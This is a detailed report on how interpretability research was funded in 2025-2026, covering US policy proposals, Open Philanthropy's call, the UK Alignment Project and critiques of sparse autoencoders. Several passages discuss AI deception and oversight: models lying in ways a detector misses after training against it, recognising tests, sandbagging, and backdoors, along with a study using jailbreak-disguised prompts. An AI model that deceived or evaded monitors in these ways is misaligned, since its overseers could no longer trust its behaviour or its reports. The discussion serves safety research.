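IFP made its proposal on 15 March 2025 and again on 3 June in *Catalyzing a Golden Age* (2025), its response to a request about federal research strategy. Also in March, David Bau, the head of NDIF, and three co-authors submitted *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* (Bau, McGrath and colleagues, 2025). The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy organisation, followed on 10 June with a memo, *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*.

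| Proposal | How the government would pay | Agencies it would involve |
|---|---|---|
| IFP | Prizes, purchases from whoever solves a set problem, advance commitments to buy | Defence and intelligence agencies |
| Bau and colleagues | Grants, lasting support for NDIF, dedicated compute | NSF, DARPA, the energy and defence departments, and the standards agency NIST |
| FAS | Grants, prizes, tax credits, advance commitments to buy, joint research agreements, a preference in government purchasing | DARPA, NSF, NIST and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |

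None of them named a sum for interpretability. IFP wanted an effort "comparable in ambition to the Human Genome Project" but gave no budget for it, although the same June document priced a database for discovering antibiotics at $350 million over five years. Without a sum, Congress has nothing to appropriate, and nobody can compare the proposal with other uses of the money.

The comparison with the Human Genome Project is also imperfect because interpretability has no definite end product, like the sequence of human DNA, that would let anyone see how much of the work was finished. IFP said it preferred prizes and purchase commitments because researchers disagree about which methods will work. With these, the government would not have to pick a method and would pay only if someone met its goals.

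Someone would still have to set the goals for the prizes. IFP recommended prizes for fields "where a clear goal can be specified", and some goals in interpretability are clear. For example, a sponsor could hide a backdoor in a model, meaning a trigger that makes it misbehave, and pay the first team to find it. But IFP also suggested a prize for "neural network decomposition", or splitting a network into meaningful parts. Researchers don't agree on what the right parts are, so the judges would also be settling a scientific dispute. Prizes are also paid after the work is done, which suits Goodfire better than a university group that has to pay a postdoc every month.

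Bau and his co-authors emphasized access more than money. They wrote that American companies had kept the internals of their best models closed, so researchers who wanted to study "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were mostly using DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model with public files. They proposed making NDIF's method a national standard, so that outsiders could run experiments on closed models without copying their parameters. Bau, who runs NDIF, and his co-author Tom McGrath, who is Goodfire's chief scientist, had an interest in the outcome. Still, more grants would not have opened OpenAI's reasoning models to outsiders, and a NIST working group could write the standard but could not make a company adopt it.

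FAS argued most directly from the race between understanding AI models and building more capable ones. It compared the five to ten years that "AI companies project" for understanding models with forecasts that human-level AI could arrive as early as 2027. Its source for the five-to-ten-year figure was Amodei's essay, so the projection is one executive's bet rather than a view shared by the industry.

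The funding route that FAS described would also be slow:

1. The National Science and Technology Council names interpretability a "strategic priority" in its research plan.
2. The White House budget office tells agencies to follow the plan.
3. DARPA, NSF and others put interpretability in their budget requests.
4. Congress appropriates the money.
5. The agencies publish calls and choose projects.

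Federal agencies normally prepare their budget requests about a year before the fiscal year begins. Even if the Council had acted in the summer of 2025, new appropriations could hardly have reached a laboratory before late 2026, which fell within the period when Amodei thought powerful AI might arrive.

FAS's idea for government purchasing could, in principle, start sooner. An agency comparing two AI systems would treat poor understanding of a system's inner workings as part of its cost, which would give companies a reason to pay for interpretability themselves. The agency would need to rank systems by how interpretable they are, but FAS conceded that this was difficult for now and that even developing standard measures might be premature.

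The administration adopted part of the idea in July 2025. Its AI Action Plan called for investment in interpretability, according to Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*. But the Federation of American Scientists warned that the plan would remain "aspirational" without funding.

### Open Philanthropy's $40 million call

Open Philanthropy, which did not have to wait for Congress, expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months on technical safety research, including interpretability. It said it had substantially more available if the applications were good enough.

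Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, due by 15 April 2025. Open Philanthropy aimed to reply within two weeks and to invite the strongest applicants to send their research plans, timeline and budget. Small grants would usually need only a short video call, while larger ones needed more discussion. Open Philanthropy hoped to decide within about two months of the application, with legal checks before payment. The short first step saved weeks of work for people whose ideas did not fit, whereas an NSF applicant writes a full proposal before learning whether anyone is interested.

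Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million, with the upper figure five times the normal maximum in 2021. At $5 million each, $40 million would fund only eight grants. Researchers could apply for computing costs alone, for a project of six months to two years, or for funds to start a university laboratory. Nonprofits could ask for general support, and founders could ask for money to start a research organisation, although Open Philanthropy held those applications to a higher standard. Open Philanthropy described the call as "partly an experiment" to learn how much demand there was for safety funding, and encouraged people to apply even if they weren't sure they would accept a grant.

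In March 2025 IFP put private spending on AI worldwide at "trillions of dollars". Even $1 trillion would be $25,000 for every dollar in the budget for Open Philanthropy's call. That budget was what Open Philanthropy expected to grant in five months, for all kinds of technical safety research. IFP gave neither a period nor a source for its loose worldwide total, which probably includes a great deal of spending on buildings and chips. The ratio shows how small the call was beside the industry, but not how much money interpretability researchers could use well.

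Open Philanthropy divided the call into 21 research areas in five groups. It marked eight areas as favourites and three as ones it would be hard to persuade to fund. The largest group, "model transparency", had seven areas but only one of the favourites. The other groups covered attacks on models and defences against them, sophisticated misbehaviour such as faking good conduct during training, theoretical approaches to trust, and a few ideas that fitted nowhere else.

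### The seven areas on model transparency

Open Philanthropy's favoured topic was the use of white-box techniques on practical problems. Applicants had to compare the strongest white-box methods with the strongest black-box ones on the same task, according to its detailed guide, *TAIS RFP* (2025). Earlier programmes had not required this comparison. Open Philanthropy said it did so because researchers had found few cases in which interpretability methods beat black-box methods.

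Steering is a good example. Researchers increase or decrease the strength of a feature while a model runs and watch how the output changes. Anthropic did this in 2024 with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model began to bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations, though a user could also get a model to talk about bridges by asking it to. When Durmus and colleagues used features to reduce bias in a model, this worked no better than a carefully written prompt. Open Philanthropy therefore wanted projects to look for cases where prompting and further training fail and steering might succeed, such as a model that keeps concealing information after its user has told it to stop.

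Open Philanthropy also cited a case where a black-box method did better. Wu and Hilton wanted to estimate the probability of outputs too rare to turn up in ordinary testing. Estimates extrapolated from the model's internal values were worse than those from a black-box method that sampled the inputs most likely to cause the rare output. Open Philanthropy still invited projects to investigate why current techniques fail, and noted that combining white-box and black-box methods might work better than using either alone.

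Activation monitoring, the next area, means reading a model's internal values while it runs to catch bad behaviour. Researchers usually do this with probes, which Olah's criteria had ruled out in 2021 because they find only what someone trained them to find. That limitation matters less for monitoring, since a developer who wants to know when a model is writing code that cheats its tests can train a probe on examples of cheating. Open Philanthropy again required a strong baseline. If labelled examples were plentiful, the baseline was a whole language model trained on the same labels, and if they were scarce, it was a model prompted to spot the behaviour. A probe that did worse than the baseline could still be useful if it improved the baseline's results. As far as Open Philanthropy knew, nobody had yet shown that probes were useful for overseeing models in realistic conditions.

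The area on finding features was closer to what Olah had asked for. Open Philanthropy wanted alternatives to sparse autoencoders, which had become the standard tool. Sparse autoencoders rely on the assumptions that a model represents each concept as a direction in its internal values and that only a few concepts are active at a time. Some concepts may break these assumptions. A word's position in a sentence, for example, is always present, so a method that looks for rarely active features may handle it badly. Applicants had to name the specific weakness they meant to address. Open Philanthropy was less likely to fund small changes that raised the scores of existing techniques.

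Open Philanthropy also warned applicants that a powerful probe can find a concept that the model never uses. Suppose a probe seems to show that a model represents sarcasm. The researchers can train an identical probe on internal values from a version of the model randomised so that it has learned nothing about sarcasm. If the second probe does almost as well, the first probably learned to detect sarcasm from the text on its own. Such a probe might be acceptable in an alarm, but it would support a false claim about how the model works.

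Applicants proposing work on toy models, very small networks built to imitate some aspect of a large one, had to explain which phenomenon they wanted to study and why it mattered, or why a particular small network was worth reverse-engineering completely. The precedent was a network that learned modular addition. It had led to many later studies and given researchers a known answer to test new methods against. Open Philanthropy worried that the field might rely too much on that one example and wanted a wider range of them.

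One kind of interpretability benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing methods, also relies on a known answer. Researchers build networks that carry out a chosen algorithm, then check whether an interpretability method can recover it. In an existing benchmark by Gupta and colleagues, each part of the algorithm sits in its own component of the network. Real networks are much less neatly organized, so a method could do well on the benchmark and fail on them. Open Philanthropy preferred benchmarks that leave more of the network's structure to training. A benchmark that all researchers accepted would make IFP's prizes and FAS's rankings much easier to run.

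The remaining two areas concerned building models that are easier to understand from the start. In "externalizing reasoning", researchers would train small models that can do little reasoning internally and have to write it out. Companies were already developing models that reason at length in text because it improves performance. Open Philanthropy would fund only work that went beyond what commercial incentives would produce, and the reasoning had to be in natural language.

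Open Philanthropy was most sceptical about "more transparent architectures", new designs for language models. Applicants had to build a model at least as capable as Pythia-70m, a small public language model, and test whether it was easier to interpret. Translating part of a network into English did not count as progress on its own, because a matrix multiplication can also be described in English. Open Philanthropy thought the topic had been more intellectually appealing than practically promising, and admitted that it might lack the expertise to recognise a good proposal. It advised applicants who were choosing between topics to pick a different one.

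### From the call to Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy listed no recipients on the call's page, so the $40 million is announced money and the call's list of areas gives only a rough idea of interpretability's share. Four of the seven transparency areas clearly have understanding models as a main aim: features, toy models, benchmarks and transparent architectures. Activation monitoring is work on alarms, which the counting rule generally excludes. The other two would depend on the project. If all 21 areas had received equal amounts, the four would account for

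$40 million × 4/21 ≈ $7.6 million,

and all seven for $13.3 million. The true share of the four may well be lower, because none of them was a favourite and one was an area that Open Philanthropy discouraged. The favourite in the group, practical uses of white-box methods, would often fall outside the count, since a project could steer a model successfully without explaining how it works. The counting rule is strict here. It excludes some of the work most likely to establish whether interpretability is useful.

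Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is among the principal supporters of FAR.AI, a safety research organisation that secured over $30 million in commitments from several funders in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). FAR.AI plans to use the money for research and for building up the safety field. The commitments are not specifically for interpretability, and Coefficient Giving's part did not necessarily come from the $40 million.

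By early 2026 the funder was relying less on at least one of its open calls. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance closed on 25 January 2026, and the funder explained in a notice there that more of its staff would look for critical gaps themselves and try to fill them. It still expected its total giving on AI governance to grow that year and thought it would probably open more governance calls, but had not set dates. The notice covers policy work rather than technical research, so it isn't evidence that the funder had lost interest in interpretability.

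The technical safety team works in both ways. MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers, describes a placement with the team in *Coefficient Giving*. The work includes pitching neglected projects to possible grantees, helping new organisations start, and drafting a section of a future call. Jake Mendel, the programme officer who supervises the placement, lists interpretability among his subjects. Researchers who wanted a call devoted to interpretability could apply to Schmidt Sciences, whose pilot had a deadline of 26 May 2026, according to *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*.

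## The UK Alignment Project, July 2025 to 2026

Schmidt Sciences also contributed to the Alignment Project, a larger, government-run fund that covered interpretability among many other research areas. The UK AI Security Institute, a research body within Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, launched the project on 30 July 2025 to pay for research on making AI systems do what people intend. The institute ran the selection, and governments, charities and AI companies provided the money. Researchers anywhere in the world could apply.

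### From £15 million to £27 million

The fund opened with over £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The founding partners included Anthropic, the cloud computing provider Amazon Web Services (AWS), and two British public funders, UKRI and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Few partners published what they gave, but the Government of Canada (2025) announced C$1 million, which CIFAR, the research organisation that handles the money, reserved for Canadian research.

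In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced another £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million (*Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*). OpenAI, Microsoft and the Australian government's AI safety institute were among the new partners. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* puts the company's grant at $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million, which is almost half of the new money and about a fifth of the total.

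AWS also promised up to £5 million in computing credits. CIFAR listed these as an addition to the £15 million, so the headline totals probably exclude them, but the British government didn't say so explicitly. If the totals do include them, up to £5 million of the fund is credits rather than cash.

In *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Transformer estimated that Open Philanthropy, which Transformer names as its primary funder, had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The Alignment Project's initial £15 million (about $20 million) was larger, but it was announced funding for projects of up to two years. ARIA had committed much more, £59 million, to its own safety programme, Safeguarded AI.

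### What a grant covered

Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and the partners were willing to consider larger ones. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, the institute put together a package for each project, which could combine cash, computing credits and advice from its researchers. Companies could also apply, but instead of a grant they might receive venture capital in exchange for shares.

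According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the project offered to cover 100% of eligible costs, including overhead such as rent and administration that directly supported the work, while UKRI and Schmidt Sciences both cover less.

Other terms were harder on interpretability teams. The institute paid monthly in arrears, so the host organisation had to cover salaries until the money arrived. Grants could not buy equipment meant mainly for use after the project, which ruled out most servers and left teams dependent on credits. The institute recommended that projects it funded directly last only four to six months, while the fund as a whole allowed six to 24. A university can easily take four to six months to hire a postdoc, but applicants could include recruitment time in their timetables, and at least one team with British government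 money received two years of funding.

### Interpretability's place on the agenda

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* starts with the questions of how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them (AI control) and how to design systems that don't attempt them. The institute sorted the work by discipline, from the most theoretical to the most empirical. Interpretability comes eighth in the order reproduced in My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project*, after fields such as cryptography, game theory, learning theory and cognitive science, and just before benchmark design.

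The institute said it had deliberately focused on areas that it thinks the AI safety community underrates. That description fits cryptography or game theory better than interpretability, which had been prominent in both of Open Philanthropy's calls. Within interpretability, the institute's claim to be adding something rests on questions for which it knew of no prior work, which it listed separately from the established ones.

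The UK AI Security Institute required applicants to choose the one area that their proposal mostly fitted (*The Alignment Project Application Guidance*). The institute therefore knows how many applicants chose interpretability, but it did not give the number when it announced the awards.

### Lie detection

The UK AI Security Institute's *Interpretability* divides the subject into four problems. The first is whether researchers can tell when an AI system is lying. If they could, many other risks would shrink, because a developer could ask a model what it was doing and check the answer.

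Researchers usually begin with probes, but it is hard to know what a probe has learned. Suppose a team trains one to separate a model's correct answers from its lies. These differ in two respects at once:

| | Model means to inform | Model means to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| Statement is true | Correct answer | Misleading truth |
| Statement is false | Honest mistake | Lie |

The institute wants researchers to distinguish a model's intent to deceive from its truthfulness and from its credence, meaning how strongly it believes something. A probe that only detects falsehood will separate correct answers from lies, but it will also flag honest mistakes and miss misleading truths, so researchers have to test it on those as well. The institute also warns against confusing a model's own beliefs with its beliefs about the user. For example, a model that sells a customer a faulty car may represent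 "the car is sound" internally because the customer thinks so.

Training can also spoil a detector. If a developer penalises a model whenever the detector reports a lie, the model may learn to lie less, or it may learn to lie in ways the detector misses. The detector reports fewer lies in both cases. The same can happen by accident if the detector's labels leak into the training data. This is why the institute is interested in "universal lying mechanisms", internal computations that a model must use to deceive anyone. If they exist, training could not remove the signal without also removing the deception. The institute also worries that a detector that works on today's models may fail on more capable ones, and universal lying mechanisms would help with that too.

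One newer question is whether to combine probes with interrogation. An interrogator can ask the model a specific question, such as whether it copied a file, and the probe might expose a lie that sounds convincing. The institute also asks whether elaborate deception is easier to detect from a model's internals, in which case white-box methods would work better on a model after it was trained to keep a secret.

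A further idea is to use several detectors at once. If three detectors each miss 20% of lies, and their misses are independent, all three miss the same lie only

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%

of the time. If they all fail on the same lies, the figure stays at 20%. False alarms accumulate too: with a rate of 5% each, three independent detectors would raise at least one false alarm on about 14% of honest answers. Researchers would have to measure how far the detectors' errors overlap before they could say whether an ensemble was worth running.

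### Methods that still work on future models

The second problem is the cost and durability of current techniques. The institute would like sparse autoencoders that give similar value for a fraction of the cost. It also points to a known fault: they can learn concepts with "holes". Training rewards a sparse autoencoder for using few features at a time, so if it has one feature for animals and another for dogs, it can leave "animal" off whenever "dog" is on. A search for text about animals that relies on the "animal" feature then misses the dogs. An auditor who relied on a "deception" feature with holes would miss some kinds of deception without knowing it.

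More capable models may also use concepts that people lack. The institute suggests trying the methods on systems that already outperform people in a narrow field, such as chess programs, or on models trained on biological data. A researcher who found an unfamiliar concept in a chess program could at least check whether it helped predict the program's moves.

Another threat is reasoning that never appears as text. Researchers often work out what a feature means by looking at the words that activate it. If a model reasons through many internal steps before it produces a word, they may have no words to look at. The institute also proposes "interpretability agents", AI systems that would locate odd behaviour in another model and diagnose its cause. This could ease the shortage of human effort that worried Olah in 2021, although somebody would still have to check the diagnoses.

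### Changing a model from the inside

The third problem is intervening on a model's internal values. The institute judged that no such intervention had yet proved to be a reliable, central technique, much as Open Philanthropy had found with steering.

Most of the institute's proposed uses for steering are in testing. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so researchers might suppress the internal signal that it is being tested and run the test again. A model might also "sandbag", or deliberately underperform, and steering could bring out its hidden ability. The institute also wants finer control over refusals. Evaluators checking whether a model could help with a biological weapon sometimes use a version without its safety training, and leftover refusals can make that version look less capable than it is.

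More ambitiously, researchers might edit a model's beliefs. Evaluators currently have to build a convincing scenario to learn whether a model would misbehave if it thought nobody was watching. Changing the belief directly might reveal behaviour that prompts rarely bring out. But the edit could also disturb other things and cause behaviour that the unedited model would never produce.

### Finding the situations in which a model turns bad

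The last problem, "eliciting bad contexts", is to find inputs on which a model would behave maliciously. Ordinary testing depends on someone thinking of the right situation. The institute asks whether the model contains enough information for researchers to construct one instead. If so, developers could train the model on material that closely resembles real use, and its good behaviour in training would be more likely to last.

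One suggested method leaves the model alone and changes the text. For an evaluation question, it might go like this:

1. Researchers find an internal value that tracks whether the model thinks it is in a test.
2. They measure that value while the model reads the question.
3. An automatic search rewrites the question to lower the value while keeping the question's content.
4. The model answers the rewritten question, and researchers compare its behaviour.

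Because the model runs normally, any change in the answer comes from the wording. The third step needs the most care, since a search that can freely change the question may end up with an easier or different question.

Many of these projects would produce alarms or better tests but might explain little about the model, so only some would count as interpretability under the counting rule. The selection criteria were relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability (clear outputs that others can use) and the team's ability to deliver. They did not include the comparison with black-box methods that Open Philanthropy had required a few months earlier. The innovation criterion called for work beyond "incremental improvements", which may have discouraged teams from proposing careful comparisons of existing methods.

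### The first round

Applicants had six weeks, until 10 September 2025, to send a short expression of interest. The institute received more than 800 from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101, and each of those teams worked with an institute researcher on a full proposal. The 60 teams that won funding came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

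The success rate was therefore at most

60 ÷ 800 = 7.5%.

About one application in eight passed the first stage, and 59% of the shortlisted teams then succeeded. The institute had planned to report first-stage results a week after the deadline. If it did, its staff reviewed more than 100 applications a day, each with a problem statement of up to 500 words. Rejected applicants received no individual feedback.

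Dividing £27 million by 60 gives an average award of £450,000, though individual awards could be far from that. Four projects in the Canadian part of the scheme each receive up to C$165,000 a year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*).

The institute said the 60 winners span fields including mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, but did not say how many work on interpretability. The institute and three of the grantees' organisations describe eight projects in total, and understanding a model is a stated main aim of two of them.

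The project closest to the interpretability agenda is at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany. ELLIS Institute (2026) announced that its team will study how models detect that they are being tested, and will publish probing methods, steering software and benchmarks. The grant pays for five researchers to work full-time for two years. Even at the normal maximum of £1 million, each researcher-year would cost £100,000, or about $134,000 at the exchange rate OpenAI used. That is less than the annual cost of an MIT postdoc on a federal grant.

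The other is Scientist AI, from LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded. One component of the system proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can inspect the reasoning. This resembles the "externalizing reasoning" that Open Philanthropy had invited, and both approaches help only if the readable text contains the reasoning that actually produced the result.

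The counting rule excludes Surya Ganguli's award, although Ganguli was one of the five interpretability recipients of Open Philanthropy's 2021 call. The new project, with Eva Silverstein at Stanford, is about the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a network's numbers during training. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but researchers can't easily predict which of many possible solutions they will settle on. The Stanford team will test an optimiser whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The project doesn't count because, even if it works and makes training more predictable, the finished network may be as hard to interpret as before.

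The remaining five projects are less closely related to interpretability. Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere will study incentives and the design of AI systems' memory. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, described one project on correcting models that drift from their purpose during further training and another on estimating failures too rare for ordinary tests to catch. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* lists a mathematical model of how training produces misaligned systems and a study of the data needed to capture people's honest preferences. Two of these eight projects are on interpretability, but we can't estimate its share of the 60 from them because the organisations chose which projects to publicise.

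### Whether the institute awarded £27 million

In February 2026 both the UK AI Security Institute and the government described the £27 million as "available". They also expected a second round that summer, which suggested that some of the money might be for later projects. By August, however, the institute's *The Alignment Project* stated that over £27 million "were awarded" to over 60 projects in the first round.

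The later statement is clearer, and OpenAI's account supports it. OpenAI wrote in February that its grant would increase the number of projects the fund could support "in the current round". The £27 million is therefore best treated as awarded money. Some doubt remains because £27 million is also the size of the whole fund, and whoever updated the page may have reused the figure. A list of awards with amounts would resolve this.

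The Canadian grants show that "awarded" can be an imprecise term. Amii's two researchers each have C$165,000 for one year, with an option to extend for a second. Four such grants cost C$660,000 in the first year. Extending all four at the same rate would bring the total to C$1.32 million, more than the C$1 million Canada contributed. The amount spent is lower still, because the institute pays its own grantees in arrears.

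### The second round

When the institute announced the winners in February, it said applications for the next round would open in the summer. In March its website still gave summer 2026 as the expected date. By August the project's page carried a notice that applications were closed and that the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026".

The notice gives no reason. The first round may have used up the money, so a second would have needed new contributions. A change of priorities or a shortage of staff to review another 800 applications would explain the reversal equally well. It was hardest on the more than 700 unsuccessful applicants, because the institute had told them in 2025 that they could revise their proposals for future rounds.

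The institute expects to run further academic grant programmes and directs researchers to its grants page. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes two earlier schemes. The Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offered grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for work on AI security problems such as cyber-attacks and attempts to bypass safeguards. Systemic Safety Grants went to 20 projects on the risks of using AI across society, for example in finance and health care. Neither scheme focused on interpretability. A new programme on the Challenge Fund's terms would offer much smaller grants than the Alignment Project did.

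### Canada and Australia

Canada had its own small programme before it joined the British one. In June 2025 its AI safety institute funded ten projects through CIFAR at C$100,000 each for one year (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). One of them, led by Bengio, counts as interpretability because it looks at the hidden reasons behind language models' decisions (infonews.ca, *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption*). The others that infonews.ca described deal with topics such as foreign interference and models that memorise private information.

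Australia contributed through the Alignment Project, but the institute did not publish the amount. The institute puts the total for the coalition, to which Australia and Canada belong, at £27 million. That figure probably already includes the Australian money and Canada's C$1 million.

### Company money in a public fund

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft sell the kind of system the grantees study, and AWS sells computing power for them. If AWS provides all of its £5 million in credits, it and OpenAI account for between a third and two-fifths of the fund's support, depending on whether the £27 million includes the credits. Anthropic's and Microsoft's contributions would raise the companies' share. The trade publication Capacity noted in *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) that the new pledges came amid questions over digital sovereignty.

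OpenAI's grant allowed the fund to support more projects than it otherwise could have. The concern is that companies could steer research towards results that suit them. This could happen even if they never interfered with a decision, because applicants might avoid topics they expected a funder to dislike.

The institute considered conflicts of interest from the first stage onwards. Researchers who helped applicants improve their proposals could not sit on the panel that assessed those proposals, and a separate board made the final decisions. OpenAI stated that its money did not influence the selection process, and Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit, helps to administer the grant. OpenAI also announced its contribution after experts had reviewed the proposals, which makes influence less likely. That argument does not apply to Anthropic and AWS, which were partners before the call opened.

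The rules still left the funders some influence. The institute told applicants that each funder could "review and score applications according to their own criteria", but it did not publish those criteria or say which funders used them. The advisory board also has ties to companies and grantees. One adviser, Zico Kolter, is on OpenAI's board, and another, Sydney Levine, works at Google DeepMind. Bengio is an adviser too, and LawZero won a grant. The advisers' stated role is to guide the fund's direction, and nothing suggests that Bengio took part in awarding that grant. But the institute's guidance to applicants doesn't list the assessment panel's members, so outsiders can't check.

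The partners OpenAI and Anthropic could have let grantees examine the internals of their closed models, which would have been more valuable for interpretability than their cash. The published package offers cloud computing and credits for the companies' ordinary interfaces, so a team that wants to test a lie detector on a closed model still has to persuade a company separately to grant that access.

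The institute did not guarantee that grantees could publish whatever they found. It said any restrictions would depend on the funding source and the type of project, and advised applicants to check the requirements with their funder before releasing results. The right to publish matters most if the results are unwelcome. For example, several questions on the agenda concern sparse autoencoders, a technique that Anthropic has promoted, and a grantee might find that they don't work.

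## Doubts about the methods and Schmidt Sciences' pilot, 2025 to 2026

Four months before the Alignment Project opened, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, published a disappointing result about sparse autoencoders, a technique it had put a lot of effort into. Critics of interpretability soon used the result to argue for spending less on the field. In 2026, Schmidt Sciences instead offered researchers money for a pilot, with the prospect of much more if their methods could beat those that don't look inside the model.

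### Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders split a model's internal values into features, but researchers can't check whether those features are correct because nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore compared sparse autoencoders with a standard method on a practical task that they could describe without mentioning interpretability. They reasoned that if the technique were a big step forward, it should already let researchers do something they couldn't easily do before.

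The team chose to detect whether a user's prompt asks for something harmful. A prompt counted as harmful even if a jailbreak had tricked the model into answering it. To make the task harder, the team disguised some harmful prompts with jailbreaks and made some harmless ones look dangerous, such as a prompt that quotes a dangerous request but only asks how many words the request contains.

The team trained its detectors on some disguises and tested them on others, because a detector in real use will encounter tricks its developers have never seen.

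| | Training | Test on unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful requests) and Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | AdvBench (harmful requests), prompts that only seem toxic, and an internal set of chats |
| Jailbreaks | Four, including two role-playing prompts | Two others |
| Harmless requests about a dangerous text | Count its words, or ignore it | Repeat it in capitals, or find synonyms |
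| Number of prompts | 4,046 | 3,850 |

All the detectors used the internal values at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. The baseline was a linear probe, which adds up all the values at that layer with weights learned from labelled examples. The sparse autoencoder versions were each limited to between 1 and 50 features. The team expected this limit to help because a probe with a few meaningful features would be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

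It measured performance by the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Probes with a single feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features fit it and did well on new prompts of familiar kinds, but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Retraining the sparse autoencoders on chat data closed only about half of the gap to the linear probe.

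A further experiment showed where some of the performance went. A sparse autoencoder can put its features back together into an approximation of the original internal values. When the team trained linear probes on that approximation, they lost almost nothing on familiar prompts but 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. If that figure uses the same scale, the probe would misrank

1 − (0.999 − 0.048) ≈ 4.9%

of pairs, compared with about 0.1% for the ordinary linear probe. The sparse autoencoder had apparently discarded information that matters for recognising harmful intent in a new disguise.

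Smith and colleagues made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They speculated that the field had over-invested in them, though they thought the technique would remain useful in some situations.

### How far the result reaches

The team couldn't tell which of several explanations was right. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect sparse autoencoder would struggle. Or the model may contain the relevant concepts, but the sparse autoencoder learned them badly or missed them. The difference matters to a funder because training sparse autoencoders better could help only if the concepts are in the model.

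The comparison was also slightly unfair to sparse autoencoders. In an early version of the experiment, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to detect question marks. The team then noticed that only the harmless prompts included questions. It removed this and other accidental differences between the two sets, which presumably improved the linear probe too. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which compared sparse autoencoders with simple baselines on many datasets, found that simpler methods can also reveal such flaws. The sparse autoencoders rarely outperformed the baselines, and did so mainly when the labels were very unreliable or possibly when examples were scarce.

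Kantamneni and colleagues did not rule out that sparse autoencoders help with other tasks. In a later post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they said a researcher with a promising direction could reasonably keep working on a more ambitious version, which they distinguished from believing that the current versions are great.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data built from known features, so they could check the results against a right answer. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of the features. Real models may represent concepts differently from the artificial data, so the figure doesn't carry over directly to language models. Still, such a low recovery rate in a controlled case gives an auditor little reason to trust a sparse autoencoder's inventory of a real model's features.

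In DeepMind's comparison, a linear probe on the model's internals did better than an approach that first breaks those internals into meaningful parts. Both are white-box methods, so none of these results count against white-box methods in general. The comparison didn't include a black-box method, such as a second language model that reads the prompt and judges it, so it can't show whether catching harmful requests requires access to a model's internals.

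### The case for spending less

Two months after the DeepMind result, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) drew a much broader conclusion in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, published in AI Frontiers. They recommended reducing the resources for mechanistic interpretability and planning on the assumption that it will not work.

Their theoretical argument is that AI models are complex systems, like the weather. Meteorologists don't follow every molecule in the atmosphere to forecast rain, and psychologists don't trace every neuron to explain a decision. A modern model's parameters take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind is perhaps a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte, which is about a billion times smaller. If an explanation that short captured everything the model does, developers could presumably have built a far smaller model.

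The explanation must therefore leave things out, and it is likely to omit unusual cases first. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that these are often the cases in which a system becomes dangerous. For example, an explanation of how a self-driving car recognises pedestrians might be accurate on ordinary streets but wrong when somebody is lying in the road.

This is a good argument against trying to explain a whole model in a form that one person can grasp, but a weaker one against smaller investigations. An engineer who wants to know why a model deleted a customer's files needs to find only the parts that contributed to that action, and can leave the rest of the terabyte unexplained. Similarly, programmers regularly find bugs in software that none of them fully understands.

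Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record:

- In 2020, researchers tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter for a decision. The maps barely changed when the researchers replaced layers of the model with random values, so they can't have reflected much of what the model had learned.
- In 2021, researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT, an early language model. The pattern vanished when they used another dataset.
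- In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, used for a single task. These components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

The saliency maps explain single decisions, as DARPA had wanted. That is a different branch of the field from reverse-engineering, so their failure is weak evidence against it. The Chinchilla study is more damaging because it took a great deal of skilled work and still only partly explained one small ability.

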